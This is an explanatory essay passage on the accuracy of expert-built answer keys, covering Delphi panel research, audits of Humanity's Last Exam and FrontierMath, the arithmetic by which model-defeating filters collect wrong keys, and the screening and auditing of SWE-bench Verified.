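Written reasons would not necessarily have led the second panel to the right answer. "Each birth is independent" is true and sounds decisive, so the others might have ignored E if she had written only "use Bayes' rule".

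### Whether the rounds improve accuracy

In the classic experiments, run at RAND in 1968, students, mostly from UCLA, answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965 (Dalkey, 1969, *The Delphi Method*). They did not know the answers but could make an informed guess. Between rounds they saw the group's median and the range of its middle half. Across 220 questions, the median became more accurate on 89, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80.

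The feedback seems to have caused the gain. In two further experiments, students answered a second time without seeing anyone else's answers. The median answer improved on 9 questions and worsened on 9 in the first experiment, and improved on 4 and worsened on 7 in the second.

Dalkey explains the gain by observing that students who changed their answers tended to have been less accurate than those who kept them. As these students moved toward the middle, the group's result moved toward the better answers. He compares this to two forces acting on each person, one toward the group's median and one toward the truth, and found that the pull toward the median was much stronger. The answers also converged faster than they improved, so a narrow spread in the second round made the group look more accurate than it was.

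This mechanism works only if the people who are right stay put. In the genetics example, the second panel fails because E gives in.

Later assessments disagreed about Delphi's value. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted rigorous questionnaires to replace it. Gene Rowe and George Wright were more favourable in their review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They found that Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Delphi groups also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and worse in one, with two ties. These counts don't measure the size of the differences. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group, and warned that laboratory versions differed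 from the original method in the panellists' expertise and in the feedback they received.

A more recent experiment found no gain. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people recruited online to make ten yes-or-no forecasts about current events. Each person then saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, two-thirds of which contradicted their own. People changed at most slightly more than one answer in ten, and about as many changes were for the worse as for the better.

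That result is less damaging to Delphi because the experiment's feedback was false. It showed everyone a majority against their own answer, including the people who were right. Honest feedback would usually have shown a majority for the right answer, since most people started with it on eight of the ten questions. People who started wrong also changed their minds at a higher rate, because there were fewer of them but they made as many changes as the people who started right. Something, perhaps the quality of the reasons, had a weak effect in favour of the right answer.

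### Reasons or bare counts

Dalkey tested whether sharing reasons makes answers more accurate. In one experiment, students whose answers lay outside the group's middle half gave their reasons, and the organisers passed a summary to everyone. A control group saw only the statistics. The reasons did not improve accuracy. But the students were guessing, and Dalkey notes that he never tested feedback containing hard information.

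The 2023 experiment can't isolate the effect of showing reasons, because all its participants saw them. Bolger and colleagues cite earlier research in which written reasons made people more willing to accept advice, but a persuasive reason can also make people accept a wrong answer.

In one review of health studies that *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* summarises, 58% of the studies that described their feedback gave panellists only statistics, and 40% gave them statistics with comments. Experts who receive only statistics are in the same position as E when she gives in.

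Anonymity does not remove the pressure to conform, because each expert can still see where the majority stands. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, also warn that panellists may treat confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise. Dalkey similarly found that students who rated themselves as more competent on a question were not reliably more accurate than the rest. The group's average rating was more useful, because errors tended to be smaller on questions with high average confidence. An organiser could use low average confidence to choose questions to check further, although this would miss errors caused by a misconception that the whole panel confidently shares.

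### What carries over to hard science questions

Dalkey's questions each had one right answer, but they differ from a typical science item in two ways that matter.

Delphi looks less promising for multiple-choice questions than for numerical estimates. Guesses about a quantity, such as the number of telephones, can be too high or too low, so their errors partly cancel and the median is a sensible target. Multiple-choice answers have no median, so the feedback can only show which option is most popular. If that option is tempting but wrong, the feedback draws more people to it.

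The other difference, which favours Delphi, is that E can prove that the answer is 3/32 and her colleagues can check the proof in a few minutes, whereas no student could prove how many telephones Africa had. Sharing reasons should therefore help more with science questions than with almanac questions, provided that the experts write their reasons out in full and the others have time to check them.

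This is still a prediction, because Dalkey's students and the online forecasters were not specialists working on hard questions in their own field. The anonymous online discussions among radiologists in Duggan and colleagues' study come closer, but the study measured agreement between panels, not accuracy. An experimenter could test the prediction by giving specialists science questions with proven answers, then sending some panels the full reasons for each answer and others only the counts. The most informative questions would be those that only one expert on a panel gets right at first.

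### AI evaluations that use Delphi

Two medical evaluations from 2026 took their reference answers from Delphi panels that specialists had already held. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* compared language models with the conclusions of an international panel of spine surgeons. Of the 77 surgeons who joined the panel, 58 completed all three rounds. If at least 75% endorsed a proposition, it counted as strong agreement. Propositions with 50% to 75% support went to another round, where they needed 66% to count as moderate agreement. The rest had no consensus.

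With 58 surgeons voting, a proposition could reach moderate agreement even if 19 rejected it. Another 19 had left before the end, and if those who disagreed with the emerging consensus were more likely to leave, the final percentages overstate the agreement. The evaluation describes the consensus as expert opinion, not clinical truth, and notes that it depends on where the panellists practise. Because 61% of them came from Europe, a model that departs from the consensus might be wrong or following practice elsewhere.

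*Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* took its questions from an international Delphi study of bone stress injuries, which runners and other athletes get from repeated loading. Experts rated the models' answers to ten questions, some based on statements that the whole panel had endorsed and others on statements where a few members had disagreed or abstained. The researchers repeatedly asked another nine questions, on which the panel's level of consensus varied, to see whether the models' answers stayed the same.

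In both evaluations, specialists had used Delphi to agree on what they recommend, which is closer to a grading criterion than to the answer to a science question. Delphi is better suited to setting criteria because experts' agreement on what a good medical reply should contain is part of what makes a criterion appropriate, while their agreement has no bearing on whether the chance of a disease is 1/9 or 3/32.

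Other recent evaluations collected expert comments without running Delphi rounds. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), which tests how models conduct medical consultations, three experts voted separately to keep or delete each proposed grading criterion and suggested changes. A criterion needed two votes to stay, and the developers' system then used the comments to merge and reword those that remained. The experts did not vote again after seeing one another's reasons, so a lone objector could not persuade the other two. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used a meeting instead. Its panel reviewed questions about lung disease independently, discussed their disagreements and removed any question for which they could not establish a stable answer. They fixed the answer key before collecting the models' replies.

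Researchers have also tried replacing the experts with language models. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, models repeated a Delphi study in which pathologists had forecast the future of AI in their field. The models answered 180 questions in five trials, at several randomness settings. Every combination of model and setting reached consensus on a larger share of the questions than the pathologists had. This is expected, because a model's five answers come from the same training and so probably share the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five pathologists.

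## What audits found in expert-made answer keys

An audit is a second check of a finished answer key, made after votes, arbiters or Delphi rounds have settled the reference labels. Auditors have checked two of the hardest tests of AI models, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. Experts wrote the questions in both and other experts reviewed them, yet published estimates of the share of faulty items range from 5% to 42%. Part of that range comes from errors the reviewers missed, and part from different definitions of an error.

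### Five minutes per question

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics and chemistry to the humanities. Each has a short answer that a grader can compare with the key. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, released the exam in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they collected the questions.

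Contributors submitted each question with its answer and an explanation of why the answer was right. The submission system first gave the question to several leading AI models and rejected it if they answered correctly. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check and went to human reviewers.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in relevant fields. In the first round, they rated questions and suggested improvements. In the second, organisers and reviewers chose the best questions for the test. The instructions allowed about three to five minutes per question, and reviewers did not have to verify the whole rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes.

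The five-minute limit is understandable, because one pass over 13,000 questions takes nearly 1,100 hours at that pace. At an hour per question, it would take one person more than six years of full-time work. But five minutes is too short to redo a long derivation or to check a claim about an obscure insect against the literature. In that time, a reviewer can judge whether a question is clear, whether it seems hard and whether the rationale sounds right. Approval of a question in Humanity's Last Exam therefore meant only that an expert had noticed nothing wrong with it, whereas GPQA's validators answered each question without seeing the key.

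Phan and colleagues added slower checks. They had students from leading US universities solve a sample of the questions in full. When a student reported an error, the organisers, the student and the question's contributor discussed it until they agreed. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report faulty questions through a bug bounty.

### Four error rates for one test

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and noticed that some of the keyed answers looked wrong. It then audited the text-only questions using human review and AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the keyed answers to 29% (± 3.7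 percentage points) of these questions.

Phan and colleagues revised their paper in response and published three lower figures of their own:

| Source | Questions | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published research directly contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees with the answer | 25% |
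| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer after several have reviewed it | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole public set | Experts disagree with the answer after an audit | 15.4% |

The choice of subject explains little of the gap, because narrowing the whole test to biology, chemistry and health raises the rate by less than 3 points. Counting every question that drew even one objection adds another 7 points. The other reviewers did not uphold the objections to those additional questions, so more than a quarter of the questions that drew an objection (7 out of 25) were cleared.

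An invented example shows how far the counting rule alone can move the result. Suppose that 10% of a test's keys are wrong. Each reviewer objects to 80% of the wrong keys and, mistakenly, to 5% of the sound ones, and the reviewers err independently:

| Rule for calling an item faulty | Reported share |
|---|---|
| The only reviewer objects | 12.5% |
| At least one of three reviewers objects | 22.8% |
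| At least two of three object | 9.6% |
| All three object | 5.1% |

All four figures describe the same test and equally careful reviewers. Under the "at least one of three" rule, more than half of the questions counted as faulty have correct answer keys. Adding reviewers raises the share of questions counted as faulty under this rule, but lowers it under a rule that all reviewers must agree.

Whether a panel can settle a disputed answer also depends on the kind of evidence. One question that FutureHouse criticised asks how long a drug stays usable after someone punctures its ampule (a sealed glass container that holds a single dose) in a sterile environment. The key gives one hour, citing the US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the standard as applying that limit to vials, and concluded that a pharmacist must use an ampule immediately. Anyone can look up the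 standard, so a panel should be able to settle this dispute.

A question about snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, is less clear. It asks what the adults have been recorded eating, and the keyed answer is nectar. FutureHouse found no good source for that, and a study of the stomachs of related insects found aphids and some pollen but no nectar. However, the question is multiple choice, and three of the four other foods come from species found only in New Zealand, which has no snakeflies. A solver can rule those out, leaving nectar and fungus. An auditor will mark the key wrong if the standard is whether the literature supports "nectar", but may accept it if the standard is whether nectar is the best option.

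Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer in the key is oganesson, a synthetic element of which physicists have made only about five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that published lists of the noble gases on Earth leave it out. The contributor was going by its position in the periodic table. Whether the key is wrong is debatable, but the question is defective either way because its answer depends on what "noble gas" and "terrestrial matter" mean.

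Phan and colleagues defend their figures by saying that disagreement at this level is normal for difficult benchmarks written by experts, and that physicians often disagree on complex health topics. They also report cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper, or some other essential fact, that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. A single reviewer would have rejected those questions. They add that some outside reviewers looked for a source that supported the answer on its own when the task was to pick the most plausible option, and that some questions draw on contributors' hands-on research experience, which a literature search will not confirm.

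The defence of using several reviewers is sound, and so is the point about multiple choice, at least for questions like the one on snakeflies. The appeal to research experience is weaker, because if only the contributor knows the answer, nobody else has validated the reference label. Similar disagreement in other benchmarks does not make any of these keys more accurate.

None of the four figures measures the share of keys that are wrong. Reviewers can wrongly agree with a contributor, and a contributor whose answer a student disputed had a reason to defend the question. Published research can also be out of date, in which case FutureHouse's method counts a correct key as contradicted. FutureHouse also had an interest in the result, because its agents lose points when a key conflicts with the papers they find. It has published HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of the questions that passed its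 checks. Phan and colleagues responded with HLE-Rolling, a version of the test that they plan to update as people report errors.

### An attempt to repair the whole test

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They judged each item's question, answer and rationale separately, and divided the work into two stages.

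The first stage was meant to find items that could be used without changes. Outside specialists marked each of the three parts as valid or not and added short notes. Several AI models then attempted every question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. In-house experts reviewed the specialists' verdicts and the models' results. They kept an item unchanged only if both the question and the answer seemed right and they saw no serious ambiguity, and 668 items met this standard.

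In the second stage, two outside teams each independently proposed a repair for every item that looked fixable. They corrected the question first, then the solution, then the answer, and could not change what the item was meant to test. AI models sometimes suggested further repairs. In-house experts then chose one version or combined several, producing 1,143 repaired items. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

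Unlike an ordinary arbiter, the in-house experts considered every item and used the models' attempts as an additional source of doubt, so they could still question a key that the specialists had wrongly accepted.

Not all of the 1,143 repairs corrected a wrong answer. Among the mathematics items that did not pass the first stage, 59.6% had a valid answer, 36.8% had a wrong one, and 65.9% had a faulty rationale. A faulty rationale is a good reason to check an item more closely, but it doesn't affect scores. Other repairs fixed garbled notation.

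One repaired item concerns speculative decoding, a way to make a language model write faster. A small "draft" model proposes the next word, and the large "target" model accepts it with probability

min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where each P is the probability that model gives to the word. The question asks how often the target accepts a word if the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, their ratio is 1, and the target always accepts. The original key said "less than 1", because graphics chips use different routines for the two roles and rounding makes the probabilities differ slightly. An engineer who has watched this happen might defend the original answer. Zhai and colleagues decided that the question was about the algorithm, not the hardware, and changed the key to exactly 1.

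A physics item about excitons contained a plainer error. An exciton is an electron bound to the positively charged gap it left behind. The original solution confused three energies and got a negative value for the exciton's Rydberg energy, which sets the scale of the binding and has to be positive. The corrected solution gives 0.5 electronvolts (eV), with binding energies of 2 eV for the lowest level and 0.08 eV for the third. These numbers fit the standard formula for a flat material, which divides the Rydberg energy by (n − ½)² for level n: 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 and 0.5 / 6.25 = 0.08. Checking this takes a minute once somebody has picked the right formula.

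Zhai and colleagues compared models from late 2025 and early 2026 on the old and new versions, using only questions without images. The "edited items" in the table are those whose question or answer changed:

| Model | All items, old | All items, new | Edited items, old | Edited items, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
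| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores rose by 8 to 12 points on the full test and by 30 to 40 points on the edited items. The models' ranking stayed the same, except for a tie that disappeared in the new version. The models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better on the edited items, which suggests that some of their apparent overconfidence came from errors in the answer key.

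The table also allows a rough estimate of how many items had a fault that could affect a score. If the models' results on unedited items stayed the same, dividing the gain on the full test by the gain on the edited items gives the edited items' share of the test. For GPT-5.2, this is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and the result is nearly the same for most of the other models. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a change to the question or the answer. That is well above the 15.4% that Phan and colleagues estimate for the public set, but it includes corrections to notation that an expert might not have objected to.

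Part of the models' gain may come from how the key was repaired. The team treated disagreement between models and the key as a sign of possible error, so it paid more attention to items that the models had been marked wrong on. If the in-house experts were also more likely to accept a new answer that several models had given, scores would rise even where the old key was right. A fairer check would have outside experts solve a sample of the repaired items without seeing the models' answers or the old key.

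### The 689 uncertain items

Zhai and colleagues left an item uncertain if settling it would require making unusual assumptions, consulting an authoritative outside source, drawing on knowledge their reviewers lacked, or resolving a disagreement between experts. A better panel could solve some of these problems, but not all.

Many of the items are uncertain because Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check an answer independently. In other subjects, they left doubtful items in the uncertain group. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers marked about three-quarters of the rationales they examined after the first stage as uncertain and almost none as wrong. These figures are weak evidence about the quality of those questions. A scholar of the right ancient language might settle a translation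 in an afternoon, and the team tagged each uncertain item with the expertise needed to resolve it.

The physics results are more surprising, because physics was among the subjects the team tried to repair and physicists are easier to find than specialists in dead languages. Reviewers were uncertain about 67% of the physics rationales they examined. Only 30% of the physics questions seemed clearly well posed, compared with more than 92% in mathematics. A physics question often depends on a simplification that the writer took for granted, such as ignoring friction or treating a material as perfectly flat. Two physicists who make different assumptions can both calculate correctly and get different answers.

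More experts would not settle a question that is missing an assumption, because somebody has to choose one and add it to the wording. If the original contributor can't be reached, the repaired question may test something other than what they intended. More experts would also not help when an answer rests on one laboratory's unpublished observation, because somebody would have to repeat the experiment. A panel could only give an opinion about whether the claim is plausible.

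The uncertain group makes up 27.6% of the test, so it is unclear how to treat a model's score. A model that matches 40% of those keys gets 11 percentage points of its total from answers that nobody could confirm. Dropping the uncertain items leaves 1,811, but those come mostly from subjects where experts can easily check one another, so the test would measure less of what its designers wanted. Publishing scores with and without the uncertain items would at least show how much they affect the result.

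### FrontierMath before and after its audit

Answer keys in mathematics might be expected to have fewer errors, because a proof settles whether an answer is right. FrontierMath is a set of math problems that usually take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, developed it with help from more than 60 mathematicians. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check exactly.

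In the original review, described in *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), expert mathematicians checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity and rated its difficulty. Other reviewers then rechecked a random sample and found errors that needed correcting in about 1 in 20 problems. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this rate with those of other major benchmarks and promised more review and larger rewards for reporting errors.

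In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. It released a corrected version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the changes, with the research-level problems of Tier 4 listed separately:

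| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The hardest problems were not more likely to contain errors, although Epoch AI gave up on a larger share of them.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults only as "small but critical errors", and Epoch AI has not published a breakdown of what the reviewers missed. A few earlier corrections give some idea. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, staff found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. In one, the grading program had rejected correct solutions, and five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gained credit when Epoch AI regraded them. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI also corrected the wording of a public sample problem after noticing that several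 models had correctly answered the problem as written, while the answer key apparently matched the problem its author had meant to write.

Small errors do more damage in FrontierMath than in GPQA, where a chemist could still pick the keyed option on a faulty question. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted FrontierMath's answers to be nearly impossible to guess, so many of them are very large numbers. The answer to the misworded sample problem, for example, is 281,718,171,540. If an author forgets one case in a count, the key may be off by one, and the grading program will mark every correct solution wrong.

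Different definitions alone can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%, since both figures describe errors that needed correcting. If the sample reviewed in 2024 had the same 42% error rate as the later set, the second reviewers, who found errors in 5%, would have caught only about one faulty problem in eight. This is a rough guess, because the 2024 sample came from an earlier and smaller collection, and problems added later may have been worse.

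Such a low detection rate is plausible because few people can check these problems. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said that the problems he saw were not really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. A reviewer who reads the author's solution line by line also tends to follow its reasoning. Solving the problem from scratch would be a better test, but it could take days. An AI model can attempt every problem many times without seeing the solution, and by 2026 models were strong enough that a mismatch with the key was evidence of a possible error in it.

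The true error rate may still be higher or lower than 42%. An AI-assisted audit can miss a mistake that the model and the problem's author both make. A human reviewer may also accept a false objection from the model, although a mathematician can usually check a specific objection more easily than a whole solution. Outsiders can't repeat the audit, because nearly all the problems are kept private so that they don't end up in training data. FutureHouse and Alibaba could examine Humanity's Last Exam because anybody can download it.

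Every model scored higher on the corrected version, and the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Such scores were hardly possible on the old version, because faulty items made its maximum accuracy far lower. The stability of the rankings is understandable, because every model loses the same point when a twelve-digit key is wrong. It also explains why the errors went unnoticed for so long, since anyone who used the test only to compare models would have seen nothing odd.

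### How a difficulty filter collects wrong keys

FutureHouse blamed the errors it found on the rule that a question had to defeat AI models. The arithmetic shows why this is a reasonable suspicion. The following inputs are assumptions, not measurements:

- 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key.
- The filter keeps 95% of the questions with a wrong key, because a model passes such a question only by making the same mistake as its writer.
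- The filter keeps 10% of the sound questions, because the models solve the rest.

Of 1,000 submitted questions, 50 have wrong keys and 950 are sound. The filter keeps 47.5 of the 50 and 95 of the 950. Among the 142.5 survivors, a third have wrong keys. In general, if p is the share of submitted keys that are wrong, w the share of those that the filter keeps, and s the share of sound questions that it keeps, then

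share wrong after the filter = pw / (pw + (1 − p)s)

Better models make the problem worse, because they solve more of the sound questions and leave the wrong keys behind:

| Share of sound questions that the models fail | Share of survivors with wrong keys |
|---|---|
| 30% | 14% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 2% | 71% |

Human review after the filter has to be very good to undo this. In the 10% case, if reviewers removed half of the wrong keys and none of the sound ones, 20% of the remaining keys would still be wrong. They would have to catch nine in ten wrong keys to get back to the 5% that contributors started with, which is unlikely with five minutes per question.

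The published counts for Humanity's Last Exam allow a rough estimate of the share of wrong keys. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them. If 5% of all attempts had wrong keys and the models failed on 95% of those, about 3,300 of the 13,000 keys, or 26%, would be wrong. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because nobody knows the initial error rate and many attempts were probably new versions of the same question. Rewording a question until the models fail may also introduce ambiguity, and prizes of up to $5,000 for the best questions gave contributors a reason to keep trying.

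The scores in *HLE-Verified* can help test the explanation. Questions with correct keys got into the exam only if they were too hard for the models of the time, but a wrong key could let in an easy question. Questions with wrong keys should therefore be easier than the rest once their keys are corrected. Assuming edited items make up 26% of the test, GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the other items and 52% on the edited ones after repair. Grok 4.1 scored about 24% and 43%, and only Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both. The selection effect would produce higher scores on the edited items, but there are other explanations. The unedited items include the uncertain ones, whose doubtful keys would lower scores, and models helped with the repairs, which may have raised scores on the edited items.

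Filters differ a great deal in how strongly they favour wrong keys. In the example above, a question with a wrong key is 9.5 times as likely to survive as a sound one. GPQA's filter required non-experts to fail, and under the assumptions used earlier for that test, a question with a wrong key was only about 1.15 times as likely to survive. The non-experts failed most of the sound questions anyway, so the filter removed few of them. FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems, although Besiroglu and colleagues describe no rule that models must fail them. A hard test can therefore end up with wrong keys without such a filter, perhaps just because its problems take days to check.

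Auditors can look for wrong keys by finding questions on which strong models agree on a different answer from the key's, as in the statistical audit of GPQA. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder did this with MMLU, an older and easier multiple-choice test, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions and examined 69 on which the models' shared answer conflicted with the key. The key was wrong on 63 of them, and the models' answer was right on 61.

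Those 63 errors are 1.2% of the questions, but the true error rate may be higher because models can give the same wrong answer as the key. The method works best on easy questions like these, where current models rarely all make the same mistake.

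## Code review and software tasks

Unlike most science questions, a programming problem can have many correct solutions. Evaluators therefore usually check an AI's code by running tests on it or asking experts to read it, rather than by comparing it with a stored answer.

Both methods come from ordinary software development. An open-source project keeps its code in a public repository, often on GitHub. Users report problems in posts called issues. To fix a problem, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the pull request and either merges it, asks for revisions or rejects it. Maintainers use the project's test suite to help them decide, and developers often add new tests to show that a fix works.

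### Three questions about one change

Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, once had an issue report about a date field that crashed when a visitor submitted an extremely large year. A study could ask reviewers three questions about that report and a proposed fix.

One question is whether the reported defect is real. This has a right answer, which a reviewer can find by submitting a very large year and seeing what happens. The question is harder to answer if nobody has said what the software should do. For example, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether they were missing something. The behavior could have been a bug or a deliberate choice.

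Whether the change works also has a right answer, as long as the issue specifies what a working fix must do. The Django issue requires only that the field not crash. However, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that the test written for the original fix requires the exact text "0-0-0" for a date that would have caused the crash. A developer could reasonably return whatever the visitor typed, as Django already does for other invalid dates, which would stop the crash but fail the test.

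A maintainer also has to decide whether to merge the change, which depends on how readable the code is, whether it follows the project's conventions and how much work it will take to maintain. Two maintainers can agree about everything the code does and still decide differently, so the d/2 bound on experts' errors applies to the first two questions but not to the merge decision.

### How three developers screened each problem

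SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects into problems for AI models. A model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, then writes a change without seeing the tests. The change must pass the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, as well as older tests that check for damage elsewhere. These tests replace an answer key, so the typical defect in a problem is a test that rejects correct changes.

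OpenAI found that such defects made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the problems. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers reviewed each problem separately.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* gave them two scales:

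| Rating | Is the issue clear? | Are the tests fair? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | They accept every correct solution |
| 1 | There are gaps, but one sensible reading | They may reject unusual solutions |
| 2 | It is vague what success would look like | They may reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or look for something else |

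The developers could see the original fix and its tests, but not the discussion below the issue, because the models wouldn't see it either. They had to explain each rating and say how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 5.

OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings for each problem, which is the "any expert says yes" rule that the radiologists used for fractures. It dropped any problem that scored 2 or 3 on either scale or had another major fault. The raters flagged 38.3% of the problems for an unclear issue and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. About 540 remained, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified.

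The scikit-learn issue about the ignored setting is an example of what the reviewers were looking for. Its test required a warning in the exact words that the developers had agreed on while discussing the fix, and a model had almost no chance of guessing those words.

OpenAI published the individual ratings, so other researchers could count the disagreements. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) grouped the ratings into "severe" (2 or 3) and "not severe". With this grouping, all three developers agreed about clarity on 1,110 of the 1,699 problems and about the tests on 981. All three rated only 61 issues as severely unclear, although at least one developer did so for about 650. All three rated the tests as severely flawed for 321 problems, and at least one did so for about 1,040.

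When three people split over a yes-or-no rating, two of the three pairs disagree. Two developers rating the same problem therefore disagreed 23% of the time on clarity and 28% of the time on the tests. If each problem had one right rating, at least 12% of the clarity ratings and 14% of the test ratings were wrong. Some of these splits were probably not errors, because the line between 1 and 2 depends on whether a developer considers a rejected solution "unusual" or "perfectly reasonable".

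The rule probably discarded many sound problems, as OpenAI acknowledged, but that was acceptable with 1,699 to choose from. The number of bad problems it failed to remove matters more.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5% to 10% of the test's problems are invalid. They found 85 problems that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved, read 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved problems gives about 6% of the test, and extending it to problems that only one or two of the submissions had solved gives 10%. They judged strictly, rejecting one problem because its issue mentioned only negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes.

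### The audit of 138 hard problems

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem independently, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged. The review found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

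In 49 of the 82, a solution had to match details of how the developer had written the fix to pass the tests. One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the issue doesn't mention. A solution that gives the function another name fails before any test of its behaviour can run. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. The original fix for a problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, had dealt with three separate issues. The benchmark showed models only one of these issues but tested them on all three. The remaining seven had other faults.

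The 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems. Unfair tests are one of the main reasons a strong model fails, so choosing the problems it failed also selects for faulty ones, much as the difficulty filter for Humanity's Last Exam selected for wrong answer keys. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If one in ten of the others were faulty, the share would be about 24%. It would reach 59.4% only if about 215 of the problems that o3 solved reliably were faulty too.

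But some of those 362 problems are flawed. A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. An audit of failures will also mostly miss tests that are too weak, because they make a problem easier.

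Aggarwal and Hu used two AI models to check all 500 problems for overly strict tests, and counted a problem as faulty only if both models thought the tests would reject some reasonable fix. On problems whose status was already known, mostly from human ratings, the models caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 117 of the 500, or 23%. The two kinds of error roughly cancel in that total. If 112 problems really had overly strict tests, the models would be expected to catch 100 of them and wrongly flag another 17.

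The share of problems the judges flagged rose with difficulty, from 5% of those that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions solved to 85% of those that none solved. To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and then regraded code changes that had failed. On flagged problems, 61% of those changes passed, compared with 29% when they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Some of the 61% may be wrong changes that the looser tests let through. The judges may also be less accurate on borderline problems, because their accuracy was measured on known cases where the original reviewers had been unanimous or there was other strong evidence.

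The true share of faulty problems is probably higher than Brand and Denain estimated. They found faults in 35% of the 40 hard problems they read, while OpenAI found faults in 59%. The margin of error on the 35% figure runs from about 22% to 50%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The two groups also selected different sets of hard problems. Six engineers will usually notice more than two researchers, and OpenAI's engineers may have applied a different standard.

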